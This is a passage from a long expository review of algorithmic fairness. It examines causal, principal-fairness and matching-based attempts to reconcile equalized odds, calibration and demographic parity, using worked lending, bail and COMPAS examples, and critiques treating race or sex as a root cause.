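The proof applies Chouldechova's identity to each world. If the outcome rate is the same in both worlds, which is causal parity, then equality in any two of the predictive value, the true positive rate and the false positive rate brings equality in the third. This matches the exception for groups with equal base rates. Rahmattalabi and Xiang stress that causal parity differs from equal base rates, and the lender example shows this, since it has causal parity although the actual base rates are 56% and 64%. Without causal parity, the original impossibility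 result still applies.

The premise is harder to satisfy for some outcomes than for others. A lender's perception of race is unlikely to change whether someone repays a loan. In Rahmattalabi and Xiang's applications, however, the outcome is a decision, such as whether a firm hired someone or an officer arrested them. Causal parity then means that perceived group made no difference to those decisions on average, and it fails in the data where one would most suspect discrimination.

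Their example of a classifier that passes all their tests uses only variables fixed before the perception. Causal parity alone does not guarantee that such a classifier will pass. Suppose half of all job applicants have a degree. A firm hires 80% of those with a degree and 40% of the others when it perceives them as group 0, but 60% of both when it perceives them as group 1. It hires 60% of applicants under either perception, so causal parity holds. If a classifier predicts that everyone with a degree will be hired, those predictions are right 80% of the time when the firm perceives applicants as group 0 and 60% of the time when it perceives them as group 1.

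The classifier works if perceived group makes no difference to the outcome at any value of the earlier variables, because those variables then have the same relationship to the outcome in both worlds. The theorem still holds without this stronger condition, but only because of a trivial classifier that predicts "yes" for everyone.

### What happens to the actual groups

Rahmattalabi and Xiang tested their approach on 100,000 simulated job applicants. Men and women were equally qualified, but interviewers and employers favored men, which raised men's chance of being hired by 10.5 percentage points. The researchers estimated the interview score and hiring decision each person would have received as a member of a baseline group, and trained a model on these adjusted data. They made one version that corrected for discrimination from the interview onward and another that corrected only the hiring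 stage. The table gives the ordinary gaps between men and women, in percentage points, with predictions compared against the recorded decisions. PRem is a conventional method that penalizes discrimination during training.

| Model | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (pre), from the interview onward | 0.9 | 10.9 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
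| Causal (post), hiring stage only | 8.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| PRem | 14.1 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

The model that came closest to demographic parity was furthest from predictive parity, which roughly follows from the arithmetic. Gender is a root in this simulation, so the base rates also differ by about 10.5 points. When each prediction is equally common in both groups, the calibration gaps must average to the full difference in base rates.

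On the causal versions of the same measures, the "causal (pre)" model had gaps of exactly zero. Rahmattalabi and Xiang say this is "by design", because the method replaces every outcome with an estimate from a fair world. The zeros therefore come from changing the outcome, as in the work on fictitious fair worlds. Rahmattalabi and Xiang also argue that the ordinary gaps are an unreliable guide because they rely on unfair recorded decisions, which is a good reason not to demand predictive parity against those records.

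Their second test used records of vehicle stops in New Orleans. They estimated that perceiving a driver as Black instead of white at the search stage raised the chance of arrest by 8.2 percentage points. When they imagined perceived race changing at the arrest stage instead, the estimate fell to 3.9 points, because the later test takes the search and its results as given. If officers searched a driver because of race and then arrested the driver for what they found, the later test would not detect discrimination.

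The model that corrected from the search stage onward also had the smallest ordinary gaps of the five models tested on these data. Its demographic parity gap was 1.1 points, compared with 6.5 to 9.6 for the others, though a predictive parity gap of 6.4 points remained. It was slightly less accurate, at 92.1% compared with 92.4% to 93.3%. So the causal approach can reduce gaps between the actual groups, even though its criteria do not require that.

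The reliable applicant from group 0 could still object that the lender rejects 43% of the people in group 0 who would repay and only 25% of those in group 1. Rahmattalabi and Xiang's best reply is that the lender would have made the same decision had it perceived the applicant as a member of group 1. They want to hold a particular decision-maker responsible for its own conduct, which they consider closer to how discrimination law works. If schools caused the difference in degrees, an investigator can choose an earlier moment and examine the schools. But the applicant's loss came from the lender's decision to rely on degrees, and examining the schools does not settle whether the lender should have done so.

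### People whom a decision would affect in the same way

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, imagine changing the decision instead of the protected attribute. Suppose a judge must detain or release each arrestee, and the outcome is whether the person commits a new crime before the case ends. Each arrestee has a type, T, which consists of two facts: whether they would commit a crime if detained and whether they would commit one if released. Principal fairness requires the decision to be independent of group among people of the same type:

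R ⟂ A | T.

Equalized odds has the same form but conditions on the recorded outcome, which the judge's decision may have influenced. Of two people who commit no crime while in jail, one might have committed a crime if released and the other might not have.

Imai and Jiang's numerical example has two groups of 500 arrestees. The judge detains the same share of each type in both groups.

| Type | Share detained, both groups | Number in group 1 | Number in group 2 |
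|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: new crime either way | 80% | 150 | 100 |
| Preventable: new crime only if released | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Backlash: new crime only if detained | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Safe: no new crime either way | 20% | 150 | 200 |

Principal fairness holds, but all three statistical criteria fail. The judge detains 50% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, so demographic parity fails. Among people who commit a new crime, the judge detains 60% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, so equalized odds fails. Among people who commit none, the rate is 40% in both groups. Among detainees, 60% in group 1 and 45% in group 2 commit a new crime, so calibration fails. The three criteria fail because the groups contain different mixes of types, and the recorded outcomes combine types that the judge treats differently.

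The strongest answer to a complaint about unequal error rates is that a safe arrestee has a 20% chance of detention in either group. Group 1's reoffenders are detained at a higher rate because a larger share of them are dangerous, not because any type of arrestee is treated more harshly in that group.

This answer no longer works when the decision cannot affect the outcome. If applicants in the lending example would repay or default regardless of the lender's decision, there are only two types, and they match the recorded outcomes. Principal fairness is then equivalent to equalized odds. The lender fails that criterion, so the applicant's complaint is still valid.

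### When does principal fairness imply the three criteria?

Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies all three statistical criteria if type is independent of group, T ⟂ A. Principal fairness means that the decision is independent of group given type, R ⟂ A | T. By the contraction rule, these two independences make group independent of the decision and type jointly. Because the decision and type determine the recorded outcome, A ⟂ (R,Y), which implies the three criteria.

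The condition T ⟂ A concerns what people would do, so it does not by itself equalize recorded base rates. If everyone in both groups is preventable and the judge detains only one group, nobody in that group commits a new crime and everybody in the other does. But Imai and Jiang note that the condition does imply equal base rates when combined with principal fairness. The case in which their criterion agrees with the other three therefore falls under the familiar exception of equal base rates.

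To derive principal fairness from the three criteria, they also assume monotonicity, meaning that detention never causes a crime, so the backlash type does not exist. With this assumption and T ⟂ A, principal fairness is equivalent to the three statistical criteria taken together.

Without monotonicity, all three statistical criteria can hold even when the judge treats people of the same type differently across groups. Suppose each of the four types makes up a quarter of both groups. In one group, the judge detains half of every type. In the other, the judge detains 70% of the dangerous and safe people and 30% of the preventable and backlash people. In both groups, each of the four combinations of decision and outcome then contains a quarter of the people, so the three criteria hold. Yet safe people are worse off in the second group, where 70% of them are detained instead of 50%.

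When the mix of types differs between groups, principal fairness can conflict with a form of calibration. One might want people who receive the same decision to have the same mix of types in every group, which would require T ⟂ A | R. Imai and Jiang's example violates this requirement, because 48% of detainees in group 1 are dangerous, compared with 36% in group 2. The proof that equalized odds conflicts with calibration applies here with T in place of Y. If some people of each type receive each decision, principal fairness and T ⟂ A | R can both hold only when the groups have the same mix of types.

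Imai and Jiang acknowledge that T ⟂ A will often fail, because discrimination can link race to social and economic conditions that affect behavior. They therefore prove a conditional version of their result. If type is independent of group among people with the same background W, principal fairness within each background implies all three criteria within that background. W might include historical conditions, the parents' circumstances and the person's own experiences.

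They warn against treating this result as a reason to compare only people with the same background. A variable in W can be a close proxy for race, so a rule that is fair at each value of W can still discriminate through that variable. The three criteria can also hold within every background but fail for the groups as a whole. For example, the lender approves every applicant with a degree and none without one, so no criterion fails within either set.

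Principal fairness also allows a rule to treat an individual differently because of their group. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people with higher scores are more likely to belong to group 1. A rule selects members of group 1 with scores of at least 0.8 and members of group 0 with scores of at least 0.4. It satisfies principal fairness because it selects 36% of each type in each group, but a person with a score of 0.6 is selected only if they belong to group 0. A single cutoff of 0.4 would treat that person the same way in either group, but it would violate principal fairness by selecting 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0. Because the mix of types is the same in both groups, the rule with separate cutoffs also satisfies all three statistical criteria.

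No one can observe a person's type, because each arrestee is either detained or released. Imai and Jiang show how to estimate the share of each type if monotonicity holds and the recorded features include everything relevant that the judge used. For instance, the share of dangerous people in a group equals the crime rate that would result from detaining the whole group.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave a judge the scores from a risk assessment tool only when the case number ended in an even digit. In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, the scores appeared to widen an existing difference in how the judge treated men and women and had little effect on racial differences. The tool does not use gender, so a test of its inputs alone would not have revealed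 the effect on gender differences. The judge also saw police affidavits and sometimes heard from lawyers about an arrestee's ties to the community. Imai and colleagues lacked this information, so they checked how much their conclusions depended on it.

### Matching people across groups

*Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposes matched equalized odds and matched predictive parity, which are the ordinary criteria applied to a matched sample. To build that sample, an analyst pairs people from the two groups who are alike in other respects and leaves out those without a partner. This makes observational data more like an experiment. Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), presents this approach as a way to resolve the impossibility.

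In the lending example, matching on degrees keeps 400 people with a degree and 400 without one from each group. In each matched group, the lender approves 320 of the 480 people who would repay and 80 of the 320 who would not. The true positive rate is 67%, the false positive rate is 25%, and 80% of approved applicants repay. The comparison of two worlds gave the same figures, because both methods give both groups the same share of people with degrees.

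More generally, suppose the analyst matches on features X, and group membership doesn't help predict the outcome among people with the same X. The matched groups then have equal base rates. If the prediction also depends only on X, it has the same relationship to the outcome in both groups, and all three criteria hold. So the proof of compatibility again relies on equal base rates, which the analyst obtains by choosing the sample.

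According to *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024), Beigang also argues that an unfair system would fail both matched tests to the same extent. This is nearly right for yes/no decisions that fully satisfy calibration. Suppose the groups have equal base rates, their outcome rates match among both approved and rejected people, and approval carries some information about the outcome. Then the groups must have equal approval rates, and equalized odds follows.

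Predictive parity, which is measured only among approved applicants, is too weak for this argument. Suppose half of each matched group would repay. In the first group, a lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. In the second, it approves 40% and 10%. Matched predictive parity holds, because 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups. But an applicant who would repay is half as likely to get a loan in the second group.

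### Does matching work on COMPAS?

Honenberger and colleagues tried matching on COMPAS data from Broward County. They sorted defendants into 18 categories by sex, three age ranges and whether they had zero, one or more than one prior conviction. Within each type of charge, they then deleted or duplicated records until Black and white defendants were equally common in each category. These are the gaps in percentage points for battery charges, where they deleted records, and theft charges, where they duplicated them.

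| Charge | Data | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Unmatched | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery | Matched | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Theft | Unmatched | 16.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Theft | Matched | 9.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

Matching reduced the error-rate gaps by a third to a half, but the gap in predictive value for theft grew slightly. Black defendants still had a higher false positive rate in every data set the researchers built. They also made closer matches on randomly chosen pairs, which left a false positive gap of 8.4 points, but those pairs looked so different from defendants in general that the researchers advised against using them.

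Honenberger and colleagues measure how far matching resolves the impossibility by subtracting the predictive value gap from the equalized odds gap. A smaller difference is weak evidence of reconciliation and less informative than the two gaps themselves, because a tool that failed both tests equally badly would also score close to zero.

The remaining gaps could mean that COMPAS treats similar people differently, or that the matched people were not similar enough. For instance, people with two and fifteen prior convictions fall into the same category, "more than one." The researchers also mention hidden variables such as socioeconomic status. They worry about the opposite error too, since matching on prior records would hide part of the unfairness if racial profiling gives Black defendants longer records.

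The matched criteria give no result when nobody in one group can be matched with anybody in the other. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) adapts an example of this from the philosopher Brian Hedden. In one room, ten people have a 90% chance of committing a crime and ten have a 10% chance. In another, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. A system that knows these chances flags everyone above 50%. It flags one of the ten innocent people in the first room and four of the ten in the second, although it applies the same rule to everyone. An analyst matching people across the rooms by their chance of offending would find no pairs. Rahmattalabi and Xiang faced a similar limit and removed 21% of the New Orleans data because some categories contained drivers of only one race.

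Another reply is that it is unclear when two applicants count as alike apart from race. If one has a lower income than the other, that may be a difference separate from race, or income may be part of what it means to belong to a racial group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that Beigang's matched pairs assume a definition of race that separates it from correlated traits, and that other scholars dispute this definition.

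Matching compares the reliable applicant without a degree to a member of group 1 who would also repay and also has no degree. Both are rejected, so the applicant can object to the use of degrees but not to unequal treatment of the groups. Beigang's thesis supports this conclusion by separating the fairness of predictions from the fairness of allocating benefits. A prediction could pass a matched test while the allocation remained open to criticism.

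However, matching reaches its result by leaving people out. The lender wrongly rejects 240 people in group 0 and 160 in group 1, but the matched sample contains 160 from each. The 80 people omitted from group 0 account for the whole difference in the number of wrongful rejections. They can object that the test treats them as irrelevant because group 1 has too few people like them.

### Do the causal tests agree with one another?

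Di Bello and colleagues propose yet another causal version of equal error rates, which they call causal equal protection. Taking the prediction to be a conviction, it requires

P(R=1 | do(A=1), do(Y=0)) = P(R=1 | do(A=0), do(Y=0)).

Setting Y=0 makes everyone innocent, whatever their group. The formula then measures whether group affects the risk of conviction in any way other than through guilt. It looks almost the same as the formula for equal false positive rates, but that one compares only people who are in fact innocent.

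The difference changes the result for the earlier lender that approves careful applicants. That lender fails ordinary equalized odds because employers pay group 1 better. But setting repayment does not change who is careful, so the lender approves half the population in every case and passes the analogous test for loans.

The table applies the error-rate tests to both lenders, assuming that their decisions do not affect repayment.

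| Test | Approves careful applicants | Approves people with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equalized odds | Fails | Fails |
| Two worlds, changing the lender's perception | Holds | Holds |
| Two worlds, changing how employers or schools treat people | Fails | Fails if schools caused the gap in degrees |
| Principal fairness | Fails | Fails |
| Matched equalized odds | Fails when matched on carefulness | Holds when matched on degrees |
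| Causal equal protection | Holds | Holds only if group did not influence education |

So the tests measure different things, even when they are called equalized odds. An auditor could pass or fail either lender by choosing a different test or by changing when the hypothetical intervention happens.

Passing a causal error-rate test may not help with calibration either. The lender that approves careful applicants passes such a test but still fails calibration. Beigang's *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that in some realistic circumstances, every counterfactually fair algorithm violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. So even if causal criteria are compatible with one another, an institution that must also meet the statistical criteria can face a conflict.

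### Does redefinition change the subject?

One could object that these proposals reuse the names of the original criteria for other conditions, and so do not reconcile the criteria themselves. Silva warns against blanket claims that a causal concept and a purely probabilistic one are equivalent, and the warning applies here. Equalized odds compares how errors fall on the people who actually belong to each group, which none of the causal versions does.

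Whether this matters depends on why people care about error rates. If unequal rates are only a symptom of unfair treatment, a better test for unfair treatment is an improvement. In a related argument about the impossibility theorem, Green and Hu (2018) argued that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

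Di Bello and colleagues defend this view with examples in which error rates mislead, including one from Beigang that they adapt to criminal trials. In this example, courts use age as evidence of violent crime. Christians are younger than Muslims in one county and older in another, for reasons such as migration. Innocent Muslims are therefore wrongly convicted more often than innocent Christians in one county and less often in the other. Equalized odds would imply that the system is biased against a different religion in each county. Yet nobody's religion affected their verdict, so Di Bello and colleagues conclude that no one can complain of religious bias, though a young defendant might complain about the use of age.

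Error rates can also be equal when everyone in a group is treated unfairly. Suppose a jury is biased against Black defendants, but prosecutors bring many weak cases against Black people and only strong ones against white people. The weak cases lower the rate at which the jury convicts innocent Black defendants, while its bias raises that rate. If the two effects cancel, the false conviction rates are equal for both groups, even though each Black defendant would have been more likely to be acquitted on the same evidence if they had been white.

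These examples show that unequal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for one kind of unfairness, but the distribution of errors may still matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Lazar and Stone the view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. It also describes what Grant calls evidentiary unfairness, in which reliable people from poor neighborhoods struggle to show that they are reliable because they lack the features that usually indicate it. The applicant without a degree can make both complaints, even if the lender treated no one differently because of their group. The lender could answer them by collecting better evidence, such as a record of paying rent on time, but not by pointing to a matched applicant whom it also rejected.

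Di Bello and colleagues themselves reject part of the defense that the other causal tests provide. They consider an innocent defendant from a minority whom a court convicts partly because of low income and childhood exposure to violence. People with the same history would have faced the same risk in any group. But if discrimination caused that history, the defendant would have been less likely to have it, and so less likely to be wrongly convicted, had they belonged to the majority. Di Bello and colleagues think the defendant can legitimately complain about the court as well as society, because those who design a court system should take its social context into account. A comparison that matches people on income, or that imagines changing only the court's perception of race, would miss this effect of discrimination.

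Their own test can be demanding in another way, because meeting it may involve explicit use of race, which many fairness rules require decision-makers to ignore. Suppose segregation means that innocent Black people live closer to high-crime areas, so honest witnesses more often report seeing them near a crime scene. Banning eyewitness testimony would be excessive, but Di Bello and colleagues would let a court give the same testimony less weight when the defendant is Black, to equalize the risk of wrongful conviction.

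## Is it right to treat race or sex as a root cause?

The main argument for placing race or sex at the root of a causal graph is that they come first in time. People have their ancestry and sex chromosomes from conception, before they go to school, earn an income or meet a police officer, so none of these later events can cause race or sex. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, found the assumption that such attributes are root causes in almost every model they examined that defines fairness through counterfactuals.

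But the order of events only rules out arrows from later variables into the protected attribute A. A root cause must also share no hidden common cause with other variables, and parents could be a common cause of a child's race and schooling. We also can't learn from the order of events how people came to be in the data. The assumption is easiest to defend for sex at birth in a whole population, a case Fawkes and colleagues liken to a large randomized trial.

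### Selection can create a gap that group does not cause

Take again the lender that approves everyone from group 1 but only careful applicants from group 0. Half of each group is careful (U=1), independently of group, and the chance of repayment is P(Y=1) = 0.2 + 0.4U. Group therefore has no effect on repayment. Let S be whether a person is in the lender's repayment data. The graph is

A → S ← U → Y.

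Each group has 1,000 applicants. The data contain 500 from group 0, all of them careful, and all 1,000 from group 1, half of them careful. Suppose an analyst uses these data to test the prediction R=U, that careful people will repay.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of repayment | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share predicted to repay | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 1.00 | 0.33 |
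| Repayment among those predicted to repay | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Repayment among the others | (no one) | 0.20 |

No arrow points into A, yet the recorded base rates differ by 20 points. The prediction is calibrated, but it fails equalized odds and misses demographic parity by 50 points. It is counterfactually fair because group does not influence carefulness. Without selection, counterfactual fairness would have guaranteed demographic parity.

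Selection can also hide an effect. If belonging to group 1 raised everyone's chance of repayment by 20 points, the same lender would record a base rate of 60% in both groups.

Fawkes and colleagues trace the problem to ignorability, the condition that X(a) ⟂ A, where X(a) is the features a person would have as a member of group a. If A is a root and the background factors are independent of it, then X(a) has the same distribution whatever group people actually belong to. Assigning the drug at random achieves this in a drug trial. In data on law school applicants, it would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of features as the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone there if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades.

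They also give an example in which the assumption produces an unfair result. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study. Someone who does well enough to apply to law school despite the disability is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding grades without it. A model that assumes ignorability instead predicts that this person would have had the grades of an average applicant who doesn't have the disability.

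Even if ignorability holds in the whole population, selection can destroy it. Fawkes and colleagues prove that it survives only if

P(S_{A←a}=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a) = P(S_{A←a′}=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a′)

for all groups a and a′ and all features x that occur in group a. Each side compares a person's chance of entering the data with the average chance in a group, and the ratio must be the same whichever group the person belongs to. The lender violates this condition. A careful person in group 0 is twice as likely to enter the data as the average member of group 0, but in group 1 the same person would be no more likely than average. A census or a random sample satisfies the condition. If selection depends on both group and features, it usually holds only when effects happen to cancel.

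The condition can be tested. If it holds, no kind of person in group a can have a chance of entering the data above P(S=1 | A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a′), because no probability exceeds 1. Fawkes and colleagues applied this test to Adult, the income data that Anthis and Veitch used in their experiment. Women were about 48% as likely as men to be in the data, so no kind of woman should have had more than about a 48% chance of being included. But the compilers included everyone in the census data who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who met the rules was certain to be included. Therefore no model with sex as a root and independent background factors can give the true counterfactuals for these data. Passing the test would be only weak evidence for such a model, because the test detects only large violations.

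Selection does the most damage to methods that convert one group's data to the level of the other. The method of Plečko and Meinshausen, for example, assumes that A is a root. If an analyst uses it to convert group 0 in the lender's data to the level of group 1, half of the careful people in group 0 must count as careless so that both groups have the same share of careful people. Approving everyone who counts as careful then satisfies demographic parity, with 50% approved in each group, but it creates two problems that the original prediction didn't have. A careful person now has a 50% chance of rejection in group 0 and none in group 1. Calibration also fails, since 60% of the rejected people in group 0 would repay, compared with 20% in group 1.

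Fawkes and colleagues prove more generally that counterfactually fair predictions are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if ignorability still holds after selection. When it doesn't, a method that assumes race or sex is a root cause still produces demographic parity in the data, but it doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness for individuals. Sorting causal paths into fair and unfair also becomes harder to justify, because the usual formulas for the effect along a path require independent background factors. Using a graph to choose one criterion is easier to justify, because Anthis and Veitch's graphs include selection. Here selection depends on a predictor, so their theorem supports choosing calibration, which the original prediction satisfies.

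The COMPAS data are also a selected sample, because they contain only people whom police had arrested. If police arrest people of different races on different grounds, the 12-point gap in rearrest rates could be larger or smaller than any effect of race on rearrest.

### Parents, age and region

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because they doubt that ignorability holds for it even in the whole population. In the United States, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighborhood. The child's race did not cause these circumstances, but they affect almost everything that researchers later measure about the child.

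Consider the graph

applicant's group ← mother's group → family wealth → repayment.

As in the earlier example about a mother's race, suppose there are two equally large groups, and 90% of applicants in each have a mother from their own group. Of the mothers, 70% in group 1 and 30% in group 0 are wealthy. Applicants from wealthy families repay 80% of the time and others 40%, whatever their own group. Then 66% of applicants in group 1 and 34% in group 0 come from wealthy families, and the base rates of repayment are 66% and 54%, respectively. Setting every applicant's group to 1 would give a repayment rate of 60%, and so would setting it to 0.

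The whole gap in base rates is spurious, as in the earlier example of the poor town. Counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee demographic parity either. A lender that approves everyone from a wealthy family is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own group, but it approves 66% of group 1 and 34% of group 0.

If the data include family wealth, the results for a root cause can be recovered among people whose families are equally wealthy. At each level of wealth, the two groups repay equally often and the lender treats them alike. If the data omit wealth, the graph can still show a hidden common cause, usually as a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. But without data on wealth, the analyst may be unable to separate its effect from the effect of group.

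Age and region can cause the same difficulty. Race doesn't determine how old someone is, but migration and differences in birth rates can leave one group younger than another, and settlement history can leave groups in different regions. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model allows for such confounders. In their COMPAS analysis, 3 points of the reoffending gap came from age and sex. If they had treated race as a root, they would have attributed those points to race.

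If we also protect the mother's race, as Kusner and colleagues recommend, family wealth becomes a descendant of a protected attribute, and the lender that relies on it is no longer counterfactually fair. But the mother's race was correlated with her own parents' wealth, so the same problem arises one generation back. Fawkes and colleagues ask when, if ever, we could stop and call the attribute a root.

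This matters most for Kusner and colleagues' proposal to replace the outcome with a substitute that they expect to be independent of A. In the example, the applicant's group does not cause family wealth, so a substitute could use wealth. But wealth is more common in group 1, so the substitute would have unequal base rates, and the impossibility theorems would apply to it as they do to recorded repayment. Selection has the same effect, since carefulness is more common in one group in the lender's data.

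### Is sex separate from its effects?

Some critics object to the arrows out of A as well. A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that social categories do not work this way. Graphs of the Berkeley admissions data show department choice as an effect of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that mathematics counting as a male subject is part of what it means in our society to be a man or a woman.

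Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain this with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing that the pope is infallible help make Catholicism the religion it is. A causal graph could instead show them as effects of being Catholic. If that graph were modular, it would imply that being Catholic would keep its meaning and all its other effects even if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but they claim that the category itself would change if its defining practices did.

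They then argue that the same must be true of any group we want to protect from discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, acts irrationally and unkindly, but this is a different wrong from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as a lesser type, earlobes would become a category worth protecting. The "direct effect" of sex is therefore objectionable because of the social patterns that the graph represents separately as "indirect effects".

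This explains why we protect sex and not earlobes, but it does not show that the patterns are part of sex. Governments regulate asbestos because it causes lung disease, but the disease is not part of asbestos. The argument is stronger against large hypothetical changes. We can ask how an admissions office would treat one applicant whose form gave a different sex without changing what sex means. But if we ask how it would treat women if they had always applied to mathematics as often as men, we are imagining a society in which being a woman might mean something else.

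If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there is no basis for sorting causal paths, because the sorting requires a direct effect of sex that is separate from its effect through department choice. Counterfactual fairness is also in doubt, since it requires changing a person's sex while holding fixed everything that sex does not cause. The statistical criteria need only a record of each person's group, so they conflict exactly as before.

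Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what race would have to be for such a change to make sense. They consider three views. Biological essentialists think that races are natural divisions with inherited traits. Skeptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, which remain useful for fighting injustice, but Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that constructivists can treat race as a variable that can be set independently of its social context. That seems to leave the biological view, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

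A constructivist need not rule out race as a cause. They can believe that society would have treated a particular child differently if it had assigned the child to another race. Many causal models are meant to capture that difference in treatment. Kusner and colleagues similarly consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could perform them all at once.

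But constructivism doesn't justify treating race as a root cause. Fawkes and colleagues point out that if unequal resources are part of what race is, it is unclear what a counterfactual about race should change. If race is only an inherited trait, family wealth and neighborhood correlate with it but aren't caused by it, so ignorability fails.

### Making perception the cause

The most common reply to these doubts is to study the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposed this for observational studies of discrimination and illustrated it with the role of race in death penalty decisions. Nobody can change a defendant's race, but a prosecutor could have believed that the defendant was of another race. The treatment begins when the decision-maker forms that belief, and everything before it stays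 fixed.

The approach resembles experiments that send employers the same résumé under different names. Rahmattalabi and Xiang caution that each such experiment tests only one way of shaping an employer's perception of the applicant. Changing the applicant's zip code instead of the name might give a different result.

Kilbertus and colleagues similarly prefer to intervene on a proxy, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. They require the distribution of predictions to stay the same whatever value the proxy P is set to. Suppose P = A + N and X = 2A + 3P + M, where N and M are independent background factors. The score R = X − 3P cancels the effect of the proxy and passes their test. But R equals 2A + M, so group still affects the score by a route other than the proxy. The groups' average scores differ by 2, and demographic parity fails.

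Perceived race is not a root either. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites an experiment by Freeman and colleagues in which people were more likely to categorize someone as white if the person wore high-status clothing, and as Black if the clothing was low-status. Clothing influences perceived race, then, and may also influence a decision in other ways. Rahmattalabi and Xiang allow for this by assuming that perceived race is as good as random among people with the same earlier features. Results that rely on race being a root then hold only among people who share those features, and only if the data include every relevant feature.

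Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main objection in the later paper is about what people perceive. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. She appears to be casting a spell if she has a pointed hat and warts, but talking to herself if she has an ordinary hat. Her movements are identical, but the observers perceive different acts, rather than the same act with or without a belief that she is a witch. Similarly, research they cite found that people saw a push as more violent when a Black person did it than when a white person did.

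This creates a problem for a study of prosecutors that holds a defendant's apparent wealth and criminal history fixed while varying perceived race. Experiments have found that typically Black names lead people to form beliefs about both. If these beliefs are part of perceiving race, holding them fixed removes part of the effect the study is supposed to measure. A researcher may still have a good reason to do it, such as the view that prosecutors should treat people with equal records equally. But that is a judgment about fairness, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state it openly. They do not conclude that tests for discrimination are impossible.

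### What happened before the perception

A test of perception also ignores earlier discrimination. In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner accepts that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse decision-makers for what happened before they first perceived a person's race or sex. American law often excuses employers for this, so a study of hiring can take applicants' education as given even if schools discriminated. The law may not excuse a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students are less interested. Stereotypes probably shaped those interests, and we might want the university to counteract them.

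In their hiring simulation, Rahmattalabi and Xiang varied how strongly interviewers favored men. A test that began before the interview found more discrimination as this bias grew, but one that began after the interview gave nearly the same result at every level of bias because it took the interview scores as given. Starting later makes it more plausible that the data include everything relevant, but the test misses more of the discrimination.

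Defining race or sex as what a decision-maker perceives therefore supports only a reconciliation based on causal criteria that compare two worlds in which the same people are perceived differently. It doesn't support the claim that a prediction has removed the effects of race on a person's life. Fawkes and colleagues note that if sex changed only at the moment of application, an applicant's grades and test scores would stay the same. One would then find the counterfactual prediction by changing only the entry for sex. Any model that ignores this entry would meet the causal criterion, even if it relied on grades that discrimination had lowered.

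### When nearly everything is downstream

Moving the starting point back to conception lets the model include earlier discrimination, but it also makes almost every recorded feature a descendant of A. For a hiring decision, the choice is roughly as follows.

| When group begins to matter | Recorded features that group cannot have influenced | Discrimination left out |
|---|---|---|
| At conception | Few or none | Against earlier generations |
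| At first contact with the firm | Education and work history | By schools and earlier employers |
| After the interview | Education, work history and interview score | By schools, earlier employers and interviewers |

Rahmattalabi and Xiang object that removing every variable that race or sex could have influenced since conception leaves little or no information for a valid analysis. Kusner and colleagues likewise expect demographic attributes to influence all or nearly all recorded features. In their law school study, they believed that race and sex had biased college grades, admission test scores and first-year law school grades, so they could not use any recorded feature directly.

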